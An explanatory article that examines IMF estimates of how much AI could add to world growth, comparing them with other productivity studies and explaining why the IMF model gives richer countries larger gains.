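# IMF estimates of how much AI will add to global growth, and how unevenly

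## What the IMF's figures say and what they measure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of about 190 countries that lends to governments in difficulty and monitors the world economy, has published several estimates of how much artificial intelligence could add to world output. Two get most of the attention. In the *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), the January revision of the IMF's main forecasting report, staff economists wrote that AI might lift global growth by as much as 0.3 percentage points in 2026, and by between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. In *The Global Impact of AI*, seven IMF economists, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), used a model of the world economy to estimate that ten years of AI adoption would make world GDP 1.3 percent larger in a low scenario and nearly 4 percent larger in a high one.

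Both results are scenarios, not forecasts. They show what would follow if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they will. The January update's central forecast was for world growth of 3.3 percent in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2027. The AI figures come several pages later, among the things that could turn out better than expected, though staff thought that, on balance, the risks to growth were on the downside. Cerutti and colleagues describe their results as "scenario-based estimates rather than definitive forecasts". Their study is a working paper, a format IMF economists use to circulate unfinished research for comment, and it carries the usual notice that its views are not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management.

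### Levels, growth rates and productivity

The two results are also in different units. The working paper gives level effects, meaning the percentage by which GDP at a given date is higher than it would have been without AI. The January update gives growth effects, meaning the percentage points AI adds to the yearly growth rate.

An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year reaches 134.4 after ten years. If AI raises that to 139.8, the level effect is 4 percent, and the growth effect is the amount AI added to the growth rate each year. If AI then stops raising productivity, growth returns to 3 percent and the growth effect ends, but the economy stays 4 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

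Both numbers are based on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP rises when the same workers produce more with the same machines. If a firm produces more because it bought more machines, that is capital accumulation, and TFP does not change.

The working paper assumes a ten-year rise in TFP for a reference country, rescales it for every region, and feeds the results into the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF), which calculates paths for GDP, prices and trade. Worldwide, the assumed gains come to 0.8 percent over ten years in the low scenario and 2.4 percent in the high one. The model adds the rest of the GDP increase through investment. Higher productivity makes new equipment and buildings more profitable, so firms invest more, and the larger capital stock raises output further.

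The low scenario's 1.3 percent gain over ten years works out to about 0.13 points a year, because the tenth root of 1.013 is about 1.0013. The high scenario's gain, reading "nearly 4 percent" as 4, works out to about 0.39 points a year, because the tenth root of 1.04 is about 1.0039. By the same compounding, 0.8 points a year for ten years would leave world GDP about 8.3 percent higher, more than double the paper's high scenario.

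So the paper supports the lower half of the 0.1 to 0.8 range and nothing above it, at least on a ten-year average. One could object that the IMF's "medium term" usually means about five years, and that the gains in the model arrive early. The paper reports five-year levels too, so it is possible to check:

| World figures from Cerutti and colleagues | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| TFP after five years (assumed) | 0.6% | 1.8% |
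| TFP after ten years (assumed) | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| GDP after five years (model result) | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| GDP after ten years (model result) | 1.3% | nearly 4% |
| Average growth effect, years 1–5 (converted) | 0.16 points | 0.48 points |
| Average growth effect, years 6–10 (converted) | 0.10 points | 0.31 points |
| Average growth effect, all ten years (converted) | 0.13 points | 0.39 points |

The first five years are kinder to the range, and they still stop at 0.48, just past its midpoint.

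### Where the 0.8 comes from

The range appeared in April 2024, in a chapter on slowing world growth in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2024). That was at least a year before the working paper, so the upper end cannot have come from it. The chapter's baseline had growth falling to 2.8 percent by 2030, against an average of 3.8 percent in 2000–19, and IMF staff estimated how various developments might change that. Reforms that move capital and workers towards more productive firms could add 1.2 percentage points, while a split of the world economy into rival trading blocs could subtract up to 0.8. AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on how widely firms adopt it and whether it replaces workers or augments them. Staff asked readers to treat all of these numbers as indicative.

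For details the chapter refers to a box by Marina Tavares, who later co-wrote the working paper. She started with a model of the United Kingdom, which is highly exposed to AI and has good data on what households own. In the first run of the model, AI mainly helps workers in jobs that it complements, and UK output rises by almost 10 percent. In the second, AI also raises productivity across the board, and output rises by 16 percent, with TFP up almost 4 percent. Most of the increase happens in the first decade. Tavares put the UK's productivity gains at 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, noted that many emerging and developing economies could expect less than half as much, and put the world figure at 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year over a decade.

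The IMF does not explain how it gets from UK figures to global ones. The chapter's online annex, the IMF's *Slowdown in Global MT Growth* (2024), explains the method behind each of the other scenarios, from migration to public debt, but has no entry for AI.

An output gain of 16 percent over ten years is 1.5 percent a year, and a gain of almost 10 percent is a little over 0.9 percent a year, so the UK's "productivity gains" match the model's output figures. They do not match its TFP figure, which would give less than 0.4 percent a year. "Productivity" in the box therefore most likely means output per worker, which would explain why the same 0.1 to 0.8 appears as productivity in the box and as GDP growth in the main text.

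The bottom of the range, 0.1 points, is harder to explain. Advanced economies produce roughly 60 percent of world GDP in the data that Cerutti and colleagues use. If all of them gained at the UK's lower rate and every other country gained nothing, annual world growth would still be about half a point higher. The IMF must have assumed something else, presumably much narrower adoption, which the chapter mentions but doesn't quantify.

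The 2024 range reaches twice as high as the working paper's estimates, even though the paper takes its assumed productivity gains from the same family of UK simulations. The most likely reason is capital. Output rises about four times as much as TFP in the second UK run but less than twice as much in GIMF, so a similar productivity gain produces a much larger GDP gain in the UK run. This is an inference from the published numbers, since neither document reconciles the two.

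The IMF has continued to use the range. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, cited it at the October 2025 annual meetings and compared it with world growth "stuck at around 3 percent", in remarks carried by CCTV+'s *USA-IMF/World Economy/AI* (2025). The range appeared in the January 2026 update and again in April, in the IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026), which refers to a box in the October 2025 outlook. That box was published eighteen months after the range, so any calculation in it cannot be the range's origin. The end points have stayed the same, but the explanation for the gap between them has changed. In 2024 the IMF attributed it to the extent of adoption and whether AI replaces workers; by January 2026 it cited the speed of adoption and how far countries improve their readiness for AI.

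### The IMF's other figures

IMF officials have also used a narrower range. According to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the chief economist, told reporters in April 2026 that AI could add 0.1 to 0.4 points a year to productivity growth, and that some projections were higher. He did not name a source in the quoted remarks, but the working paper's two GDP results, after conversion and rounding, match that range. The IMF's flagship report that month still gave 0.8.

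A year earlier, an IMF report on AI and energy estimated the gain at around 0.5 percent of global output a year between 2025 and 2030, according to TechCentral's *AI to boost global GDP by 0.5% annually* (2025). The IMF judged that this outweighed the cost of the extra carbon emissions from data centres. Half a percent a year compounds to about 2.5 percent over five years, so the estimate is close to the working paper's high scenario, in which world GDP is up 2.4 percent after five years, and is not a midpoint.

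The 0.3 points for 2026 seem to go back to the autumn of 2025. EACCNY, the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York, reposted an IMF commentary on that October's outlook. In it, clearer trade agreements raise world output by 0.4 percent in the near term and a return to low tariffs adds about 0.3 percent. Those two together with AI raise it by about 1 percent, "under modest assumptions", which leaves roughly 0.3 for AI. (Over a single year a level effect and a growth effect are practically the same number, so no conversion is necessary.)

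### Spending now, productivity later

AI can raise GDP in two quite different ways, and the IMF's figures are easy to misread without keeping them apart.

One way AI adds to growth is through spending. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as investment in that year's GDP, even if nobody ever makes good use of the building. Imported chips don't raise the company's national GDP, because statisticians subtract imports, but they do raise GDP in the country that made them. Spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spend the same amount next year as this year, that spending supports the level of GDP but adds nothing to growth.

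AI can also add to growth by raising productivity, as firms use it to get more output from the same labour and capital. These gains take longer and may be smaller than expected, but they don't require new construction each year to sustain them.

The 0.1 to 0.8 range and the working paper's percentages are about productivity and the investment that higher productivity brings about. Most of the recent news about AI supporting the world economy is about spending. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that technology investment had added about 0.3 points to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That figure estimates the past effect of American companies' purchases on one country's growth, so it is not comparable to the possible 0.3 for the world in 2026. *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (Shalal and Wee, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Georgieva also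 credited spending, in this case investment in AI infrastructure, with keeping world growth at around 3 percent. The Asian benefits in the headline go to economies that supply the hardware.

The IMF's central forecast includes spending on AI. The October 2026 forecasts are based on the assumption that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. However, IMF staff said in April 2026 that their reference forecast left out any direct effects of AI on productivity because adoption was still modest in many sectors.

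The range can therefore be added to the forecast. In April the IMF expected world growth to average 3.1 percent a year in 2028–31, compared with 3.7 percent in 2000–19. Adding 0.1 percentage points from AI raises the forecast to 3.2 percent, a change that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error. Adding 0.8 points raises it to 3.9 percent, above the 2000–19 average. The working paper's high scenario gives about 3.5 percent, which would reverse most of the decline from that average.

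The two channels interact because companies spend now based on the productivity they expect later. In the same April report, IMF staff simulated what would happen if investors lowered their expectations of what AI will do for productivity. In the simulation, US investment falls by 3 to 4 percent in 2026–27, which alone reduces world output by 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When share prices also fall and borrowing costs rise, world output in 2026 is 1.2 percent below the forecast.

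## The productivity gain the IMF assumes, and how other estimates compare

Cerutti and colleagues assume the productivity gain, so their results closely follow the size they choose. The gain in world TFP is three times as large in the high scenario as in the low one, and so is the resulting gain in world GDP. If they had assumed a gain of 10 percent, GDP would have risen far more, and nothing in GIMF would have shown that the assumption was unreasonable.

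Whether the IMF is too cautious or too hopeful depends mostly on how much AI raises US total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. The working paper assumes a rise of 1.5 percent in its low scenario and 4.3 percent in its high one. For comparison, it cites two published estimates, about 0.7 percent and 6.8 percent, which differ by a factor of about ten even though both come from the same formula.

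### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, set out the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The paper treats the economy as a list of tasks. If a task accounts for 1 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 percent, and the total gain is the sum over all tasks. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. It is an approximation for small changes, because it ignores the effects of labour and capital moving between tasks in response.

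Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write the calculation as a product of four terms:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

| Term | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Profitable share of those | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
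| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

The last term is there because the underlying experiments measured savings in labour. If labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of a task, a 27 percent saving on labour cuts the total cost by about 14 percent.

It is also the term that Cerutti and colleagues leave out when they summarise the two studies. Multiplying the numbers in their summary gives 1.2 percent for Acemoglu and 12 percent for Aghion and Bunel, nearly double the totals they report. Both original studies include the term. Aghion and Bunel use 0.57 and say they took it from Acemoglu, whose published article has 0.535. The higher value probably comes from his April 2024 draft. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at no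 more than 0.71 percent, and dividing that by the first three terms gives 0.57.

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap in proportional terms. Changing exposure alone raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Changing only the profitable share raises it to 1.4 percent, and changing only the cost saving raises it to 1.0 percent.

The two exposure figures measure different things. Acemoglu starts from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 work tasks. He counts a task only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it, and after weighting by wages he gets 20 percent. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who compared AI's abilities with those each occupation requires. As Cerutti and colleagues describe that method, an occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median.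 About half of all occupations would do so no matter how capable AI was, so the 60 percent reflects how many people in rich countries have office jobs more than how much of their work AI can do. Aghion and Bunel also cite two task-by-task studies, which give 18.5 and 19.9 percent.

Aghion and Bunel have the better case, though, on the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate. Both sides rely on a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that automation would pay for itself in 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applies that figure to the next ten years and to all kinds of AI, and concedes that extending it to all kinds of AI "is not an innocuous step". Aghion and Bunel treat 23 percent as the share at current costs. The share would rise to about 50 percent within ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22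 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they fall by 50 percent a year. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost of automating a task, which also takes programming and data. That is a good reason to expect the share to rise more slowly, but it doesn't justify expecting almost no rise.

Combining the task-by-task exposure figure of 0.20 with Aghion and Bunel's other three terms gives 2.3 percent. That falls between the IMF's two benchmarks, although the IMF used a different method to calculate them.

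### Where 1.5 and 4.3 percent come from

Cerutti and colleagues take their starting point from simulations of the United Kingdom, in which AI raises TFP by 1.3 to 3.4 percent over ten years. They adjust these figures for the higher exposure and preparedness of the United States and get 1.5 and 4.3 percent. (The low figure goes up by 15 percent and the high one by 26 percent, although the adjustment should be the same for both. Rounding can just about explain this if the true adjustment is close to 24 percent.)

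The UK model comes from *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) and an earlier IMF paper by Cazzaniga and colleagues. In the model, AI increases the share of tasks that capital can do in place of workers. How much output this adds depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that capital does these tasks 30 percent more cheaply than labour, a value Rockall and colleagues take from earlier research on automation. The second is that capital's share of national income will rise by as much between 2014 and 2048 as it did between 1980 and 2014, when firms were automating routine work.

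Rockall and colleagues are open about the second assumption. Nobody knows how far AI will raise capital's share, and they wanted to compare the effects of AI and earlier automation on inequality, which is easiest if the two shocks are the same size. The assumption is sensible for that comparison but much weaker as a basis for estimating AI's effect on world output, because it presupposes that AI will displace about as much labour as the previous wave did. The model also compares an economy before and after the change, 34 years apart. The ten-year figures presumably come from the path between those two points, but the working paper doesn't explain this step.

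Rockall and colleagues also built a version in which firms decide how much AI to adopt. Adoption was significantly higher because firms save more when AI can replace expensive workers. That suggests the benchmark could be too low if it is based on the simpler version.

In the working paper, Cerutti and colleagues cite an estimate by Dale Jorgenson and colleagues that the information-technology (IT) sector added about 0.47 percentage points a year to US TFP growth in 1995–2006. The high scenario assumes a gain of 4.3 percent over ten years, or 0.42 points a year. This means AI would do slightly less for American productivity than IT did in its best decade. The low scenario assumes about a third as much.

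The 0.47 points are the contribution of one sector, while the benchmark covers the whole economy, so the two figures match less closely than they appear to. But a different method gives a similar answer. Aghion and Bunel note that output per hour in the United States grew by 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995 and by 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, a rise of 0.8 points. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) converts this rise into about 0.5 points of TFP growth. Growth in output per hour then fell to 1.0 percent a year in 2008–2017, below its rate before the boom.

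### The estimates in one unit

The World Bank figure comes from a box by Kose and Stamm on AI and world growth in the June 2026 edition. They start from world TFP growth of 0.8 percent a year and set out three scenarios for 2026–2039. AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year in the first, the midpoint of published estimates, and 1 point in the second. In the third, which they call transformative, the whole world matches the fastest ten-year productivity growth on record in any economy, and TFP grows by 2.7 percent a year, with AI contributing 1.9 points of that total.

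The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* estimated that AI could raise world GDP by 12 to 13 percent by 2040. Its simulations include lower trade costs as well as higher productivity.

Other estimates concern AI that could do most human work. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case that such AI would speed up world growth about tenfold. They found it plausible but did not think the arguments justified high confidence.

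| Estimate | Region and period | Measure | Points a year from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US, ten years | TFP | 0.07 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, low (assumed) | US, ten years | TFP | 0.15 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high (assumed) | US, ten years | TFP | 0.42 |
| IT boom, for comparison | US, 1995–2006 | TFP | 0.47 |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | Advanced economies, ten years | TFP | 0.68 (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
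| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | Advanced economies, ten years | Output per hour | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, low and high (assumed) | World, ten years | TFP | 0.08 and 0.24 |
| World Bank, three scenarios | World, 2026–2039 | TFP | 0.6, 1.0 and 1.9 |
| World Trade Organization | World, to 2040 | GDP | about 0.8 (counting from 2025) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World, no fixed date | GDP | nearly 30, if AI can replace most labour |

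Several rows are not comparable even in the same unit. GDP figures include the effect of extra investment, so they are higher than TFP figures. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.66 percent for TFP, while MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives it as 1.1 to 1.6 percent for GDP. Output-per-hour figures also include this effect, so the World Bank lowers Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 and 1.3 points to about 0.5 and 0.9 when it converts them to TFP.

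The World Bank's estimates are higher than the IMF's partly because the two institutions treat developing economies differently. Most of the studies behind the Bank's 0.6 points concern the United States and other advanced economies, but Kose and Stamm apply the same gain to every country. They describe their scenarios as illustrative upper bounds and consider this assumption especially optimistic for developing economies. The IMF scales its benchmark down for those economies, so its high scenario for the world, at 0.24 points, is less than half of the Bank's least optimistic one. The two institutions' estimates for the United States are much closer.

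The estimates in the table are also not independent of one another. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the cost saving uses both of the experiments behind Acemoglu's, and the two estimates rely on the same study of computer vision. The World Bank's first scenario is the midpoint of a literature that includes both estimates.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts savings on tasks that people already do. It has no term for the new inventions that could result when AI speeds up research. Acemoglu accepts that this could happen but assumes that it won't matter within ten years. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he dismisses the most important channel in one sentence, and argues that even a moderate shift of research towards computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research because they see no good way to quantify it, so they call their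 estimate a possible lower bound.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technologies like the light bulb, which raise growth only while people are adopting them, from those like the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects on growth last longer. The task-based formula treats AI like the light bulb. Even with the first three terms set to 1, so that AI does all work for free, it gives a one-time gain of less than 60 percent. The tenfold acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss comes from a different mechanism, in which people can use AI workers' output to build more AI workers.

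IMF staff have considered such outcomes but have not quantified them. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that the IMF held with a University of Virginia research group in December 2025. About 45 to 50 participants worked through two five-year scenarios, both of which assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. Regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow AI's spread in the "baseline" scenario but barely do so in the "runaway" scenario. Participants expected higher growth in both, especially in the runaway one, along with large job losses and financial strain.

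The note gives no growth figures for either scenario. It cites work on automated AI research in which the outcome can be "bounded or explosive", depending on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next, and warns that policymakers cannot assume any single baseline. The working paper's high scenario, by contrast, is roughly another IT boom. The two documents address different questions, but at least some IMF economists do not regard the working paper's 4 percent figure as the most AI could do. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), another IMF staff paper, reports that published estimates of the increase in the level of TFP after a decade range from below 1 percent to 35 percent, and says current estimates could prove conservative if AI accelerates innovation.

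### Do better models make the estimates obsolete?

The most common complaint about these numbers is that the cost savings come from old experiments, which used models far less capable than today's. In one, programmers using an early version of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished a small task 55.8 percent faster. In another, office workers with ChatGPT-3.5 wrote short documents 40 percent faster. In a third, customer-service staff with an AI assistant resolved queries about 14 percent faster. Acemoglu averages the last two to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel use all three, but replace the 14 percent with 25 percent because the gain grew over the first few months.

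The complaint is correct, but it matters more for the range of tasks AI can do than for the cost saving on each task. Even if AI did all of Acemoglu's affected tasks for nothing, his formula would give a gain of only 2.5 percent, well short of the IMF's high benchmark. Better models could change the result much more by widening the range of tasks that AI can do, or the range in which using it is profitable. Barhoumi and colleagues similarly write that the share of tasks automated probably matters more for growth than the gain within each task. However, Acemoglu thinks the tasks still to come are harder, with no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. He expects savings of only 7 percent on those tasks, which lowers his estimate by about a quarter.

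*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides direct evidence on newer tools. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by about 40 percent. Adding agents that write code on their own brought the increase to 180 percent.

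Most of that gain did not reach users. Developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 180 percent more commits, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions people can install. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means extra code is of little use without extra human work.

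These results can go into the formula, at least roughly. If developers' hours did not change, 180 percent more commits means 64 percent less labour per commit, more than double Acemoglu's 27 percent. But 30 percent more releases means only 23 percent less labour per release. For finished software, Acemoglu's figure is close to the saving that much better tools now deliver, because it was based on weaker models, which lowered it, and on a measure taken too early in the process, which raised it.

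The number of releases does not measure economic value, and the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues also warn that software is by far the most advanced application of generative AI, so other occupations may look different. With the first generation of tools, releases rose by about 10 percent, which is a saving of 9 percent by the same arithmetic. The saving has more than doubled since, and could rise further if AI also takes over more of the reviewing.

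## Why richer countries gain more in the model

The benchmark productivity gain applies to one country. Cerutti and colleagues scale it for every other region using measures of AI exposure and preparedness, which both tend to be higher in richer countries. This scaling happens before GIMF runs and determines which regions gain most.

### Exposure and preparedness

Exposure is the share of employment in occupations whose tasks overlap most with what AI can do. Cerutti and colleagues use the method behind Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent, which counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median on an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. With employment data from the International Labour Organization they then work out, for each sector of each region:

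exposure = employment in highly exposed occupations ÷ total employment

The exposure measure does not distinguish between jobs that AI would improve and jobs it would eliminate. Up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries, where many more people farm or do other manual work.

Preparedness is a country's score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 countries. The index is the simple average of four components. One covers digital infrastructure, another covers workers' skills and labour market policy, a third covers innovation and ties to other economies, and the last covers regulation and ethics. Each component is an average of indicators from official statistics and opinion surveys, all put on a common scale. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, India 0.49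 and Cameroon 0.34. A region's score is the average of its countries' scores.

The first equation combines the two measures:

TFP gain in region i = (preparedness of i × exposure of i) ÷ (preparedness of b × exposure of b) × access of i × TFP gain in b

Here b is the benchmark country. Access is 1 everywhere in the high and low scenarios, so it has no effect on them. A second equation divides a region's gain among three sectors:

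TFP gain in sector j of region i = (exposure of sector j in i ÷ exposure of i) × TFP gain in region i

The non-tradable sector is mostly services and construction, and the tradable sector is mostly farming, mining, manufacturing and transport. The AI-intensive sector contains the tradable industries most exposed to AI, such as finance, telecommunications, computing and pharmaceuticals.

### The United States and low-income countries

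The paper gives exposure by sector but no regional averages, so the averages here are illustrations, made by weighting each sector by its share of GDP. For the United States this gives 0.68 × 0.67 + 0.156 × 0.43 + 0.163 × 0.85, or about 0.66. For the low-income group it gives about 0.39. With the high scenario's US gain of 4.3 percent, the first equation becomes:

(0.35 × 0.39) ÷ (0.77 × 0.66) × 1 × 4.3 percent = about 1.2 percent

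Low-income countries therefore start with a little over a quarter of the American productivity gain. By sector:

| Sector | US share of GDP | US exposure | US TFP gain | Low-income share of GDP | Low-income exposure | Low-income TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-tradable | 68.0% | 0.67 | 4.4% | 51.6% | 0.47 | 1.4% |
| Tradable | 15.6% | 0.43 | 2.8% | 36.5% | 0.17 | 0.5% |
| AI-intensive | 16.3% | 0.85 | 5.5% | 11.9% | 0.72 | 2.1% |

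The order of the sectors matches the paper's chart of the assumed gains. The size of the gains is less certain, because the same arithmetic applied to every region gives a world TFP gain of about 3.0 percent, while the paper reports 2.4 percent. Cerutti and colleagues must have used different weights or timing. The ratio between the low-income and American gains is more certain. Low-income countries get at most 39 percent of the American gain in any sector, so no choice of sector weights could raise their total much above 39 percent of the American total.

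In the last row, banks, telecoms companies and software firms in low-income countries have nearly the same exposure as American ones, yet they gain less than American farms and factories do. This is because the model gives every sector in a region the same preparedness score, even though a Nigerian bank is presumably much readier for AI than a Nigerian farm.

### From productivity to GDP

GIMF takes these sector gains as given and calculates how households, firms and governments respond. Firms borrow to fund part of their extra investment, and they spread the investment over several years because rapid expansion is costly. Households that can save and borrow spend some of their expected income gains before receiving them, while poorer households spend what they earn. Demand therefore grows faster than supply at first, so inflation rises modestly and central banks raise interest rates a little.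 Later, the extra capacity brings inflation back down.

Because investment responds with a delay, the gain in world GDP grows over time relative to the gain in TFP. In both scenarios, GDP is up by 1.3 times as much as TFP after five years and by 1.6 to 1.7 times as much after ten. At ten years, TFP gains of 0.8 and 2.4 percent produce GDP gains of 1.3 and nearly 4 percent. The ten-year ratio is in line with a textbook growth model in which capital receives 40 percent of income. In that model, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises GDP by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1.67 percent.

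GIMF also links the regions through trade. Firms buy some of their investment goods abroad, so an investment boom in one region raises exports from others. Firms in the AI-intensive sector buy from one another across borders, so cheaper American output lowers costs elsewhere.

| Region | Preparedness | Exposure (illustration) | TFP gain, high scenario (illustration) | GDP gain, high scenario | GDP gain, low scenario |
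|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 0.66 | 4.3% (from the paper) | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 0.55 | 3.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 0.58 | 3.3% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 0.41 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
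| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.39 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The regions rank in the same order by GDP gain as by productivity gain, but GIMF narrows the divergence that the scaling creates. The US productivity gain is nearly four times that of low-income countries, while its GDP gain is only twice theirs.

GDP rises by 1.1 to 1.5 points more than TFP in every region, and trade is the most likely reason the gap varies so little. If the extra GDP came only from investment prompted by a region's own productivity, it would be several times larger in the United States than in Cameroon or Laos. In another of the paper's scenarios, halving the productivity gains of emerging and low-income countries reduces their GDP gain of roughly 3 points by only about 1 point. This suggests that about a third of their gain comes from other regions' productivity,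 although the paper does not report such a split.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The introduction gives the US gains as 5.6 and 1.9 percent, while the results section gives 5.4 and 1.8. A summary that Cerutti and colleagues published in May 2025 also gives 5.4, so that is probably the right figure. The preparedness of low-income countries is 0.35 in the main table and 0.38 in a footnote. The text mentions seven regions, but the tables have eight columns because low-income countries have their own.

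The abstract's claim that advanced economies could gain "more than double" what low-income countries do depends on which countries are counted as low-income. Weighted by GDP, the three advanced regions gain an average of 4.9 percent, 1.8 times the gain of the low-income group, which contains only eight countries, including Bangladesh and Nigeria. Adding the rest of the world, which the paper also describes as mainly low-income countries, brings the ratio to 2.1.

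### Why China is in the middle

China's preparedness score is higher than Italy's and close to Spain's, but its lower exposure to AI limits its gains. Cerutti and colleagues attribute the lower exposure partly to the weight of manufacturing in the Chinese economy and partly to a lower share of highly exposed occupations in other sectors.

The second explanation, differences in exposure within each sector, accounts for nearly all of the gap between China and the United States, at least at the level of the model's three sectors. If China had the American mix of sectors but kept its own exposure within each one, its average exposure would rise only from 0.41 to 0.43. If it kept its own mix but had American exposure in each sector, the average would rise to 0.62. China's AI-intensive sector has an exposure of 0.58, the lowest of any region, and its non-tradable sector is less exposed than that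 of low-income countries.

China is also the country for which a measure based on jobs is most likely to be wrong. A factory with few office workers has low exposure even if AI makes its robots much more productive. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Chinese manufacturing could benefit more than their figures suggest.

### Why rich countries' currencies fall

The model also predicts that AI will slightly lower the real value of advanced economies' currencies, especially the dollar, the reverse of the usual pattern. Normally productivity grows fastest in export industries. Their wages rise, other employers have to match them, and local services become more expensive, so the country's price level rises relative to other countries' (the Balassa–Samuelson effect). In these scenarios rich countries instead make large productivity gains in services that they don't trade, such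 as education and health care, and those services become relatively cheaper. The weaker currencies help exports enough to improve rich countries' current accounts (what they earn from the rest of the world minus what they pay to it), despite higher investment. In an April 2026 scenario that the IMF also ran with GIMF, an American AI boom likewise lowers the dollar by about 3 percent, but the US current account deficit widens because firms import so much of their new equipment. The fall in the dollar therefore looks like a more robust prediction than the improvement in the current account.

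### Does AI reverse catch-up or slow it?

Over ten years, the high scenario adds about 0.53 percentage points a year to US growth and 0.27 points to growth in low-income countries, a gap of 0.26 points. In the low scenario, the gap is 0.09 points.

In January 2026 the IMF forecast that low-income developing countries, a broader group than the paper's eight, would grow by 5.1 percent in 2027 and the United States by 2.0 percent. A difference of 0.26 takes away only about a twelfth of that lead. But much of the lead is population growth, which doesn't make anyone richer. Output per person is the better measure of catch-up, and there the IMF's April forecasts for 2027 were 2.7 and 1.8 percent. AI would remove more than a quarter of that smaller lead of 0.9 points. (The forecast for 2026 was 4.3 percent per person in low-income developing countries, but that is far above every other year in the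 IMF's table, so 2027 is a safer guide.)

So if the forecasts are right, AI slows catch-up in the model but does not reverse it. The forecasts may be too optimistic, however. According to the same IMF table, output per person grew by about 16 percent in the United States and 11 percent in low-income developing countries from 2018 to 2025. If that continued, AI would widen a gap that was already growing.

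Growth became more concentrated in 2026, but mostly for reasons outside the model. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), 32 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth in the IMF's October outlook, down from 54 in April. The strongest performers supplied AI hardware and were not very vulnerable to the energy shock from the Middle East conflict, while many low-income energy importers did badly. Kurtenbach reported that the United States and China made up more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. These are effects of spending and oil prices, so they are not evidence for or against a model of productivity.

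### How much of the divergence is assumed

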